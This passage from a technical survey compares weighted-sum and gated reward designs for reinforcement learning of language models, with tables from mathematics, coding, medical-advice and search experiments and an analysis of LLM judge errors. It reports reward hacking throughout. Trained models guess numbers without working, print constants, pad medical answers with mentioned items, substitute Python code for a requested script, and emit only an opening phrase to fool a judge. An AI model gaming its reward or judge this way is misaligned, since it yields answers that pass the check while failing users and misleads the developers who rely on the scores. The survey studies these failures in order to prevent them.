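The experiments were in mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether a response is correct. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 1 for using fewer than 200 tokens. The table reports pass@4, the share of problems the model solves in at least one of four attempts.

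| Training reward | pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Responses both correct and short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Correctness + brevity, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Brevity credited only if correct | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

When trained on the weighted sum, the model stopped working problems out and guessed a number. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, a smaller model trained the same way answered "1" without any working. The gated version worked through the problem briefly and gave the correct answer, 4. Gating lowered accuracy slightly compared with rewarding correctness alone, but cut the average length by 44%.

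The result was similar in programming, where the secondary reward was for fast programs. Training on the weighted sum lowered pass@4 from the original model's 0.459 to 0.350, and some programs printed a constant without reading their input. Training with the gate raised pass@4 to 0.595, about the same as the 0.593 from training on correctness alone, and the programs ran somewhat faster.

These experiments show that adding rewards can cause the failure even when correctness is measured well. They are weaker evidence of how often it would occur in search, because Li and colleagues chose secondary rewards that were easy to earn. Their method also assumes a single primary reward, whereas RedNote has nine hard constraints, seven of which are scored by fallible judges.

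Yuan, Fan and colleagues ran a test closer to search, in which models wrote answers with citations and the reward weighted the different scores equally. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for explanations, citation scores rose from 39.0 to 44.6, but correctness fell from 22.2 to 18.0. With the same reward, both citations and correctness improved on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions.

### Higher scores, worse medical advice

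*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines free-text medical advice, which an LLM judge has to score. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on medical questions, each with a checklist averaging about thirty criteria. A judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The models had no retrieved documents, but the reward resembled the rubrics used for search.

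They tested the result on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with grading criteria. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training checklists. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training. One is whether an emergency referral is clear and not buried in text. The same LLM judge scored both. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a standard measure, close to the 0.65 between physicians themselves.

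Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers also became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid a referral so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

To find out what the reward encouraged, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescored them. The right-hand column shows their alternative reward, which groups the criteria.

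| Edit to the answer | Change under the sum, in points | Change under the grouped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Deleting the most important advice changed the weighted sum no more than rewording the answer did, and mentioning one more item easily made up for the deletion. Developers could run a test like this before spending anything on training.

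#### Criteria that must hold together

For the alternative reward, ProRubric, a language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups that correspond to stages of a medical consultation. It does this once, before training starts. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause naming something that cancels the credit, such as delaying urgent care.

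One checklist, for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, had 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Noting that the pain followed a car accident, which the patient had just said, had a weight of 8, nearly as much as the 10 for listing urgent warning signs. ProRubric put the criteria into four groups, with weights of 59 for recognising an emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for the expected tests and 20 for clear communication. Answers no longer get separate credit for repeating what the patient said. But the groups are still added together, so an answer that fails only the emergency group scores 174 ÷ 233, or about 0.75.

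The table compares ProRubric with several other rewards for the same 4-billion-parameter model. Scores for the trained models are averages over three runs.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Original criteria, grouped without rewording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric, with rewritten groups and failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
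| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so adding them up separately caused part of the loss. The full method recovered slightly more and also improved coverage. Its answer about the feverish baby was half as long and met both criteria.

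Even so, ProRubric ended 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. The researchers attribute this to scores still being added across groups, which lets extra material earn credit from another group. That is probably only part of the explanation, because appropriateness was no better with a single group, where there are no group scores to add. This variant did learn from a weaker signal, since all responses received the same reward in about two-thirds of its GRPO groups. But a single overall score for the whole checklist also reached only 36.7.

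A checklist can also omit something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, favour this explanation for a similar reversal in their medical experiment, where judges with a rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without one preferred the original model on 78.4%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers some support. When the researchers added a criterion asking the answer to stay on topic and suit the user, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 under the sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check. Still, the new criterion and ProRubric worked better together than either did alone, which suggests that the incomplete checklist and summing the scores both contributed.

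Giving a group of related criteria partial credit when an answer met only some of them worked about as well as all-or-nothing scoring. This matters for the design of gates because the benefit in this experiment came from judging related criteria together, and strictness added little.

### Better weights, shorter answers or a stronger penalty

Developers who prefer to keep the sum could give more weight to what matters most. When the medical researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests, appropriateness was 25.3, about the same as before.

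Li and colleagues explain that GRPO limits what weights can do, because it normalizes rewards within each group of answers. Suppose four answers to a hard query are all wrong, but one is brief and earns a secondary reward with a weight of 0.1. The rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of about 0.043, so the brief answer's advantage is about 1.73. With a weight of 0.001, the rewards, mean and standard deviation would all shrink by the same factor, and the advantage would still be about 1.73. On queries where no answer earns the primary reward, any positive weight on the secondary reward has the same effect.

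In their experiments, a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity did no better than equal weights for Qwen3-4B. They also tried a deliberately flawed secondary reward for negative answers, which are correct on only about 5% of the problems. The 0.9 and 0.1 weights protected Qwen3-4B from this flaw but not the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which ended up giving negative answers almost every time. A developer could find weights that work on one model but fail on another.

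Weights can affect training without affecting the intended quality. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on models that generate formal descriptions of processes. With a Llama model, three rewards that emphasised particular qualities led to worse results on every quality than a reward without the emphasis. With a Qwen model, emphasis had some effect but made other qualities worse.

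Changing the weights during training works better than fixing them. Yuan, Fan and colleagues raise the weight of any score that lags behind the others, fluctuates or stops improving, and lower the weight of scores that are already high and stable. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with changing weights. On ASQA, correctness was 63.9 with changing weights and 58.8 with fixed ones. Developers can therefore avoid much of the damage without a gate. But the reward is still a sum at every step, so a wrong answer can outscore a correct one until the weights adjust.

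Because the medical answers had become so long, the researchers also tried halving the maximum response length. This made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1. The answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't rule out a benefit from a much stricter limit. But ProRubric's answers were longer than the shortened ones and scored almost ten points higher, so length can't be the main reason for the gap.

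The remaining option is a stronger KL penalty, the penalty that keeps the policy close to its reference model. In the medical experiment, the sum behaved as follows at different strengths:

| Coefficient of the KL penalty | Coverage | Appropriateness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| 0.005 | 28.8 | 25.8 |
| 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 |

Only the strongest penalty protected appropriateness, and it did so by preventing most of the learning. Coverage ended less than two points above the untrained model's 26.6. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in mathematics, where a weak penalty did not stop the collapse and a strong one left the model about where it started. The penalty was more useful when combined with ProRubric. With a coefficient of 0.01, the combination scored 30.5 for coverage and 48.0 for appropriateness, probably the best compromise among the medical models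 trained by reinforcement learning.

Developers can also train without the reward. Supervised fine-tuning on collected answers that had scored well on the rubrics raised appropriateness to 66.3, above the untrained model's score, with coverage about as high as ProRubric's. However, the fine-tuned model did worse on a separate test of medical knowledge.

### Where no collapse occurred

Training on a sum does not always make answers less appropriate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also covered science, general dialogue and writing, with a different model trained for each. An LLM judge scored 200 answers per domain on whether they addressed the main request, suited the user, avoided unnecessary material and separated supported claims from uncertain ones.

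| Domain | Change from the untrained model, sum | Change from the untrained model, ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The size of the fall depends partly on what the criteria reward. Many of the medical criteria require only that an answer mention something, so a model can meet them by adding a name. The science criteria require derivations, so a model can't meet them by naming a topic and has to add real but unrequested material instead. Grouping the science criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 points. The researchers do not know why writing improved.

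There were exceptions in mathematics too. When Li and colleagues rewarded two Llama models for correct and brief answers, some versions of the weighted sum made the models more accurate than before training, because they learned to reason within the length limit. Yuan, Fan and colleagues' fixed weights nearly doubled the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, which started at only 8.5%. RedNote's weighted-sum version of SearchLLM also scored better on grounding than the model it started from.

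## Gated aggregation: making a failed constraint lower the whole reward

Li, Woo and colleagues gate the reward by crediting brevity only in correct answers, and OpenAI does so by multiplying helpfulness by safety. Gates differ mainly in how much reward a failed constraint removes and in whether meeting the constraint earns any reward by itself.

### Vetoes

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto that cancels the whole reward to stop models from exploiting loopholes in a rubric. Its models follow general instructions and do not search. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only that the output be a script, and the model returned Python code.

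At each training step, CARE takes the policy's highest-scoring answer and compares it with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If an LLM judge decides that the policy met a criterion by a trick, it rewrites the criterion or adds a constraint against the trick. For the sports script, it added a constraint that the script be for a broadcast and not a program. The reward becomes:

reward = share of all criteria met × c₁ × c₂ × …

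Each c is 1 if the answer satisfies an added constraint and 0 if it does not, so a single violation makes the whole reward 0.

To measure the effect of the veto, Li, Song and colleagues also trained a model with the added constraints averaged in like any other criteria. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base on three tests of instruction following, where higher scores are better.

| Training reward | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
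| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rubric, no added constraints | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| Added constraints, averaged in | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| Added constraints, with a veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| Veto, but no reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |

The veto beat averaging on every test, though by modest margins. In the last row, the judge had no reference answer and had to spot tricks from its own knowledge. Human reviewers agreed with only 67.1% of its decisions, compared with 99.1% when it had a reference. The resulting model did worse on two of the three tests than a model with no added constraints. This is consistent with Li, Song and colleagues' warning that a veto amplifies a badly specified constraint, but they did not test averaging with the same unreliable constraints, so the veto may not be to blame.

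### A veto that pays nothing for compliance

CARE's added constraints also count towards the share of criteria met, so respecting one earns a little reward. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wanted to avoid rewarding compliance. They trained image generators on a model's prediction of human votes, together with scores for following the prompt. When they examined 205 failures of a model trained this way, they found that it repeatedly added garbled text to images and drifted towards photographs when users had asked for another style.

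They built detectors for both faults. The obvious way to use a detector is to add points when it finds nothing wrong, but the policy then has a new target and may learn to satisfy the detector instead of the user. Their one-sided veto can only take credit away:

preference credit = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the normalised preference score, which is positive for above-average images, and v is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. For a faulty image, a z of 1.5 drops to 0, while a z of −0.5 stays at −0.5. A clean image's score is unchanged.

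The table shows how often an LLM judge preferred the trained model's images to the original model's. The columns are for two predictors of human votes.

| Use of the detectors | Arena reward model | PickScore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not used | 0.642 | 0.581 |
| Points for passing | 0.526 | 0.419 |
| One-sided veto | 0.635 | 0.571 |

Adding points for passing the detectors seriously hurt the model's performance, and with PickScore the trained model lost to the original more often than it won. The veto avoided this damage but did no better than leaving the detectors out. It did change the model's strengths, with clean text accounting for 9% of its wins, up from 3%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small gap between the veto and no detectors may be noise.

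A veto should also apply only to prompts where it is relevant. Photorealism is a fault only if the user asked for something else, so Ban and colleagues had a language model label the prompts where each detector was relevant. When they applied the vetoes to every prompt, the win rate fell from 0.635 to 0.559 with the Arena reward model but barely changed with PickScore. RedNote similarly requires proper refusal when evidence is missing, a constraint that would do harm if a judge applied it to queries with good evidence.

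The image veto cancels only the preference credit. Ban and colleagues still add the scores for following the prompt, which can partly offset a fault and leave a faulty image with a positive reward. For search, the design is appealing because it could cancel the preference credit for a rich answer that contains an unsupported claim, without rewarding the policy for each citation it adds.

### Bonuses that a correct answer unlocks

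Some gates leave the main reward alone and withhold only a bonus. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, use this design to teach search agents when to search. Let A be 1 if the final answer contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and let F be 1 if the format is correct and 0 otherwise. Then:

reward = 0.8 × A + 0.2 × F + 0.4 × A × F × share of good steps

A step with a search is good if the search was necessary. To check this, the system asks the policy the search query as a plain question. If the policy gives an equivalent answer from memory, the search was redundant. A step without a search is good if another model finds no error in it.

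A correct, well-formatted answer with three good steps out of four earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 1.3. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2 no matter how sensibly the agent searched. The bonus for good steps therefore has little influence early in training, when few answers are correct, and more later.

Adding the gated bonus to the reward raised average accuracy over seven question sets from 59.3% to 64.1% for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, and from 61.2% to 67.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. The main experiments did not test the same bonus without the gate, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the gate.

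A gated bonus can still reduce accuracy. When the bonus counted only redundant searches, the 3-billion-parameter agent became less likely to search. Errors in the steps where it did not search rose from 47.5% to 52.7%, and its accuracy fell to 58.8%, slightly below the result with no bonus. Raising the weight of the full bonus from 0.4 to 0.6 also reduced accuracy, from 64.1% to 62.5%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues explain that when several answers are already correct, their rewards differ only by the bonus, so a large bonus favours short, cautious plans.

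Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGHT*, arrange their reward for search agents as a cascade:

1. If the format is wrong, the agent gets a penalty of −1 or −0.5 and nothing else.
2. If the format is right, the agent earns a score for how far the words of its answer overlap with the reference answer, plus 0.1 if it searched.
3. If the answer has no overlap at all, the agent earns 0.2 provided that the evidence it noted down contained the correct answer.

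Unlike HiPRAG, which rewards good steps only after success, SIGHT rewards good evidence only after failure. This gives GRPO something to reinforce when no answer in the group is right. Removing the evidence reward lowered average accuracy from 37.3% to 36.5%, but Zhong and colleagues did not compare the cascade with a plain sum of the same scores.

A gate can still reward wrong answers if its test is too loose. SIGHT grants the search bonus for any overlap with the reference answer. If the reference for the succulent were "fungal infection", the answer "bacterial infection" would match one word of two, so the agent would score 0.5 and also earn the bonus.

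### RedNote's product

A user's query about a sick plant comes without a reference answer, so RedNote has no simple check for success. Its judges' scores can also fall between 0 and 1, so RedNote must decide how low a score should close the gate. The same choice arises in *CONCUR* (2026), a method for training one model on several tasks. It uses each task's main score to gate a reward for length, and in writing tasks that score is the weighted share of criteria met.

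A gate can give no credit below a threshold, or it can multiply the scores so that credit falls gradually with the main score. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that the two are equivalent when the main score can only be 0 or 1. With continuous scores, its threshold versions trained unstably and produced responses that were too short. Multiplication shortened responses while matching the task reward of ordinary GRPO.

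Wu and colleagues also multiply. They first combine the m hard scores, s₁ to s_m, into a gate:

gate = [ (s₁ + δ)/(1 + δ) × … × (s_m + δ)/(1 + δ) ]^(1/m)

They combine the soft scores into a weighted average, using weights set by experts, and multiply the two parts:

reward = gate × weighted average of the soft scores

Apart from δ, the gate is a geometric mean, which multiplies m numbers and takes the m-th root. A low score pulls a geometric mean down further than it pulls an ordinary average. For scores of 1 and 0.25, the average is 0.625 and the geometric mean is 0.5.

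#### What the smoothing does

Adding the constant δ, set to 0.01, to each hard score prevents two problems with scores near zero. The program computes the gate with logarithms, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined. Tiny differences between very low scores would also have large effects. Without δ, raising a hard score from 0.001 to 0.01 would multiply the product inside the root by 10, as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, although a difference of 0.009 in a judge's score is probably meaningless. With δ, the same change multiplies the product by only 1.8.

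Without smoothing, the derivative of the gate's logarithm with respect to a score s is 1/(m × s), which grows without limit as s approaches 0. With smoothing, it is 1/(m × (s + δ)), which cannot exceed 1/(m × δ). Dividing by 1 + δ keeps the gate at exactly 1 when every hard score is perfect. A side effect of smoothing is that the gate never reaches 0, so an answer that scores 0 on every hard constraint keeps about 1% of its soft score.

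#### The succulent under each rule

The running example has two hard scores, grounding and format. Answer A is perfect on both, so its gate is 1 and its reward equals its soft score of 0.60. Answer B scores 0.2 on grounding, which smoothing turns into 0.21 ÷ 1.01, or 0.208. B's gate is the square root of 0.208 × 1, or 0.456, and multiplying that by its soft score of 0.95 gives a reward of 0.43. Answer C has a gate of 1 and a soft score of 0.1, so its reward is 0.10, and A, the right answer, now has the highest reward.

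The table shows the other rules applied to the same invented scores. For the vetoes, B's grounding score counts as a failure. For HiPRAG, the soft score is used as the share of good steps. For the one-sided veto, the soft scores are normalised over the three answers. The scales differ, so only the order within each row matters.

| Rule | A (brief and right) | B (rich and wrong) | C (needless refusal) |
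| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal average of all six scores | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Veto, as in CARE | 0.73 | 0 | 0.40 |
| One-sided veto on soft credit | 0.14 | 0 | −1.29 |
| Bonus after success, as in HiPRAG | 1.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| RedNote's product | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

Every gate ranks A first, but the order of B and C varies. RedNote's rule ranks confident advice to use antibiotics on a fungus above a refusal that does the plant no harm, while the veto ranks the refusal higher. This difference matters most for hard queries, where the policy may produce no answers like A and training can only favor one of the other two. Developers who care more about avoiding harm than about avoiding refusals have reason to prefer the veto here.

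### Nine constraints instead of two

RedNote lists nine hard criteria. Wu and colleagues do not state the value of m or whether they merge related criteria before computing the gate. If all nine enter separately, the gate takes the ninth root of their product, which brings a low product much closer to 1. The calculations below apply the published formula to invented scores, not RedNote's results, and show what share of the soft score an answer keeps when it fails one hard constraint and is perfect on the rest.

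| Score on the failed constraint | 2 constraints | 3 constraints | 9 constraints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 21% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 59% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 80% | 93% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 93% | 98% |

With nine constraints, answer B's reward is 84% of its soft score of 0.95, or 0.80. Answer A's reward is still 0.60, so the wrong answer again gets the higher reward.

A complete failure leaves 60% of the soft score. This is a much larger penalty than in an equal average of twenty criteria, where a complete failure lowers the reward by only 0.05. It also limits how much a high soft score can compensate for the failure. An answer that scores 0 on one constraint cannot receive more than 0.60, so it cannot score higher than an acceptable answer whose soft score is above that. For a failure scored at 0.2, the limit is 0.84, which gives much less protection.

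B might score lower than this, because Wu and colleagues describe the hard criteria as binary or nearly so, and a strict judge might give B a 0 for grounding. B's reward would then be 0.57, just below A's. One mistake can also make an answer fail several criteria. B states the wrong cause at the start, so it could fail the checks for hallucination in the first sentence, hallucinated claims and background knowledge. With 0.2 on all three, B's reward would be 0.56, and with 0 on all three, only 0.20. An otherwise correct answer with a wrong dose in its last line would fail fewer checks and keep more of its reward.

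Merging the criteria could make the gate stronger or weaker. Suppose the developers merge the nine criteria into three group scores for grounding, basic quality and format. If each group's score is the average of its criteria, one 0.2 among the four grounding criteria still leaves a grounding score of 0.8, and B's reward is 0.88. If each group's score is its lowest criterion, B's reward is 0.56, which is below A's. The published formula allows either result.

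The weakness comes from the root, not the smoothing. δ would have to be about one billionth for a complete failure on one of nine hard criteria to leave only 10% of the soft score. For the same reason, adding a hard criterion weakens all the existing ones. With twenty, a complete failure on one would leave 79% of the soft score.

Dropping the root would restore the penalty, and B would earn 0.20 even with nine constraints. But an answer that scores 0.9 on all nine, perhaps only because the judge is cautious, would keep 39% of its soft score instead of 90%. Using the lowest hard score as the gate avoids both problems. B would earn 0.19, and the other answer would keep 90%. The drawback is that the policy would get no credit for improving any constraint except its worst.

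### When every answer in the group fails

As Li, Woo and colleagues showed for small weights, GRPO's normalisation removes any factor that all the rewards in a group share. A gate that multiplies every reward by the same factor c therefore leaves the advantages unchanged:

(c × reward − c × mean) ÷ (c × standard deviation) = (reward − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four answers about the succulent that all blame bacteria and score 0.2 on grounding. With two hard constraints, each answer keeps 45.6% of its soft score.

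| Soft score | Reward under RedNote's product | Advantage | Reward under a veto | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | +1.34 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | +0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | −1.34 | 0 | 0 |

RedNote's product gives the same advantages as having no gate, so training makes the most polished wrong answer more likely, and the gate does nothing to weaken that update. Under the veto, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

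Groups like this are common on hard queries. If each answer has a 5% chance of being acceptable, about 44% of groups of sixteen contain no acceptable answer, compared with about 3% if the chance is 20%. A veto would waste the computation used on those groups, while a product would use it to improve the style of wrong answers.

Normalising the scores separately does not solve this. *GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each score within the group before adding them, which preserves distinctions that GRPO loses when it normalises only the total. But if all the answers in a group have the same grounding score, that score contributes nothing after normalisation, and the soft scores determine the outcome.

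The product works better than a veto when answers fail by different amounts. Suppose two answers have equal soft scores, but one scores 0.1 on grounding and the other 0.4. With two hard constraints, the second earns nearly twice as much reward, so training pushes the policy towards the better-grounded answer. A veto gives both zero. This is the best argument for a smooth gate on queries that the policy can't yet answer, but it depends on the judge reliably distinguishing degrees of failure.

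Normalisation also means that the size of a penalty can matter less than the order it produces. When a group contains only two reward values, the answers with the higher value get an advantage of √((n − K)/K), where n is the size of the group and K is the number of answers with the higher value. The gap between the values does not appear in the formula. Consider a group of sixteen with one answer like A and fifteen like B:

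| Rule | Reward of A | Reward of B | Advantage of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veto | 0.73 | 0 | +3.87 |
| RedNote's product, 2 constraints | 0.60 | 0.43 | +3.87 |
| RedNote's product, 9 constraints | 0.60 | 0.80 | −3.87 |

In this group, the product with two constraints works as well as a veto because it ranks the responses correctly. With nine constraints, the ranking reverses, and training strongly discourages the only correct answer. If the one response that differs from the rest were a refusal like C, its advantage would be +3.87 under the veto and −3.87 under either version of the product.

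### What judge errors cost

So far, we have assumed that the judges make no mistakes. Suppose instead that an answer faces nine independent checks, each of which is right 90% of the time. The chance that all nine are right is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so under a veto a fully acceptable answer loses its whole reward about 61% of the time.

These error rates are realistic. Wu and colleagues report that, on six of the hard criteria, their judges' agreement with experts ranged from 78.2% for self-consistency to 94.2% for repetition and conflict across turns. If the errors were independent, all six verdicts would be right about 44% of the time. Real errors probably overlap, which would raise that figure. The test samples also included many known problems, so ordinary answers may be easier to judge.

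A smooth gate reduces the penalty for a false alarm, but also for a real failure. Suppose we compare A and B using nine judges that each return 0 or 1 and are right 90% of the time. A meets every constraint and has a soft score of 0.60, while B fails one constraint and has a soft score of 0.95.

| Gate | A earns more | B earns more | Both earn 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veto | 37% | 4% | 59% |
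| RedNote's product | 61% | 39% | 0% |

The veto discards most comparisons, but it is right about nine times out of ten when it ranks one answer above the other. RedNote's product ranks every pair but is right only about six times out of ten. If the developer has enough compute, more training data can make up for the discarded comparisons, so random errors alone are not a strong reason to avoid a veto.

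More data only reinforces a judge's consistent errors. Suppose a judge fails any true statement missing from the retrieved documents, such as "antibiotics do not kill fungi." Under a veto, every answer containing that sentence earns nothing, so the policy learns to leave it out. Under RedNote's product with nine constraints, the answer keeps 60% of its soft score, so the sentence might survive if it made the answer useful enough to offset the loss. The policy would still learn to avoid it in most cases, since an answer without it would usually earn more.

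## LLM judges: their errors and how training exploits them

A gate protects users only if the scores it receives are right, and LLM judges supply most of those scores. Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of answers, counting how often it agrees with human labels. RedNote's calibration of its judges against experts is one such check. Training then changes the mix of answers, so the judge's error rate can rise even though the judge stays the same.

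A judge's reliability during training depends less on its average error than on the worst errors the policy can learn to exploit. Suppose a judge is wrong about 5% of the answers in a fixed test, but accepts 90% of one kind of bad answer. If that kind makes up 1% of the test, it accounts for less than one of the five percentage points. During training, every accepted answer of that kind earns a reward, so GRPO makes the kind more common. Once it makes up 80% of the policy's answers, the judge is wrong about at least 72% of all the policy's answers.

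### Citation checks on a fixed test

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, compared eight judges on a task close to RedNote's grounding checks. They took a long report on 25 topics, from calculus to beekeeping, and altered about 60% of its claims by changing dates, reversing causes or replacing the cited pages with pages on other subjects. For each of the resulting 624 pairs of a claim and a cited page, a judge decided whether the page was relevant to the claim and whether it supported it, so each judge made 1,248 decisions. One pair matched the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum with a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one, so the page is relevant but does not support the claim.

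The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted citations that were good with the share of good citations that the judge accepted. A perfect judge scores 1.

| Judge | Cost per decision, relative to the cheapest | F1 for relevance | F1 for support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.649 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.710 |
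| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 0.746 | 0.708 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.726 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.750 |

A cheap model seems to be good enough for this task. GPT-5-mini did best on relevance, and the differences on support were within the margin of error. But the two leaders, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also on the panel of six models that proposed the correct labels, which may have raised their scores. A human reviewer checked every label and settled the 378 on which the panel disagreed. On those harder labels, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but Opus scored 0.672 on support, behind GPT-5.4-mini at 0.780.

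Similar F1 scores can hide opposite errors. The last column below follows from the other figures that Leung and colleagues report.

| Judge | F1 for support | Good citations rejected | Bad citations accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 18% | about 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 47% | about 2% |

Leung and colleagues conclude that judges err mainly by rejecting good citations. This is clearly true for relevance, where people approved 79.3% of the citations and the judges approved only 42.9% to 72.0%. For support, it depends on the judge. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly accepted 14% of the unsupported claims. Because only 18.4% of all claims had real support, that amounts to about 71 wrong acceptances, compared with about 21 wrong rejections.

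Whether a judge is too strict or too lenient matters more in training than in a one-off evaluation. A strict judge withholds credit from well-supported claims, so the policy may learn to cite less or to hedge. A lenient judge rewards bad citations, so the policy can learn to produce them. The benchmark cannot measure how large either effect would be, because it uses one deliberately corrupted report and involves no training.

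### Judging whole reports

Many soft criteria concern the answer as a whole. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can tell a better research report from a worse one. It uses reports by real research agents on the same questions, scored with detailed rubrics written for each question. PhD holders and PhD students verified the resulting rankings. The benchmark contains 160 pairs, 138 triplets and 33 quadruplets of reports, and the judges had to reproduce the rankings without seeing the rubrics.

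| Judge | Better of two | Best of three | Full order of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 60.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9% | 91.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 81.3% | 84.8% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B reward model | 66.3% | 69.6% | 48.5% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33.3% | 4.2% |

The first three judges are general language models that compared the reports side by side, while the reward model scored each report separately. When the language models also scored reports separately, their accuracy on pairs fell by an average of 24.8 points, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct dropped to 52.5%. They gave most reports 80 or 85, which produced many ties. Such scoring is risky for GRPO, which uses a score for every answer and magnifies small gaps between scores, even accidental ones. Side-by-side judging was also unreliable, as changing the order of the reports moved accuracy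 by up to 7 points.

Liu and colleagues also examined 52 wrong judgements by three of the models and sorted them by cause:

| Type of error | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging by criteria outside the rubric | 63.5% | All three judges preferred a report with recent sources and test results, but the rubric gave more weight to explaining why one training method beats another |
| Gaps in the judge's knowledge | 7.7% | Qwen3 misread a Chinese unit of 100 million as a billion and called a film's real earnings fabricated |
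| Overlooking missing or invented sources | 7.7% | Gemini preferred a report with no references to one with 40 because of its precise details, while conceding that its citations might not be real |
| Taking length and layout for depth | 7.7% | DeepSeek-V3 preferred a report with diagrams and headings to one a quarter as long that cited the official specification |

In most of the remaining cases, Gemini gave no reasoning at all.

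The largest group should shrink when developers give the judge the rubric, as RedNote does. The three smaller groups contain only four judgements each, but they may matter more for training because a policy can easily learn to add precise figures, headings and extra length, whether or not they improve the answer. Using judges from several model families might reduce some of these errors, since the knowledge gaps occurred mostly with Qwen3 and the bias towards layout mostly with DeepSeek-V3.

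### A policy that stopped answering

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme judge failure that appeared by accident during a training run. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given a question and a reference answer, and decided whether the policy's response matched the reference. This is easier than judging a search answer, because the judge is given the correct answer. Yet it kept marking responses as correct when they contained only an opening phrase, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The policy learned to write only these phrases, and its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

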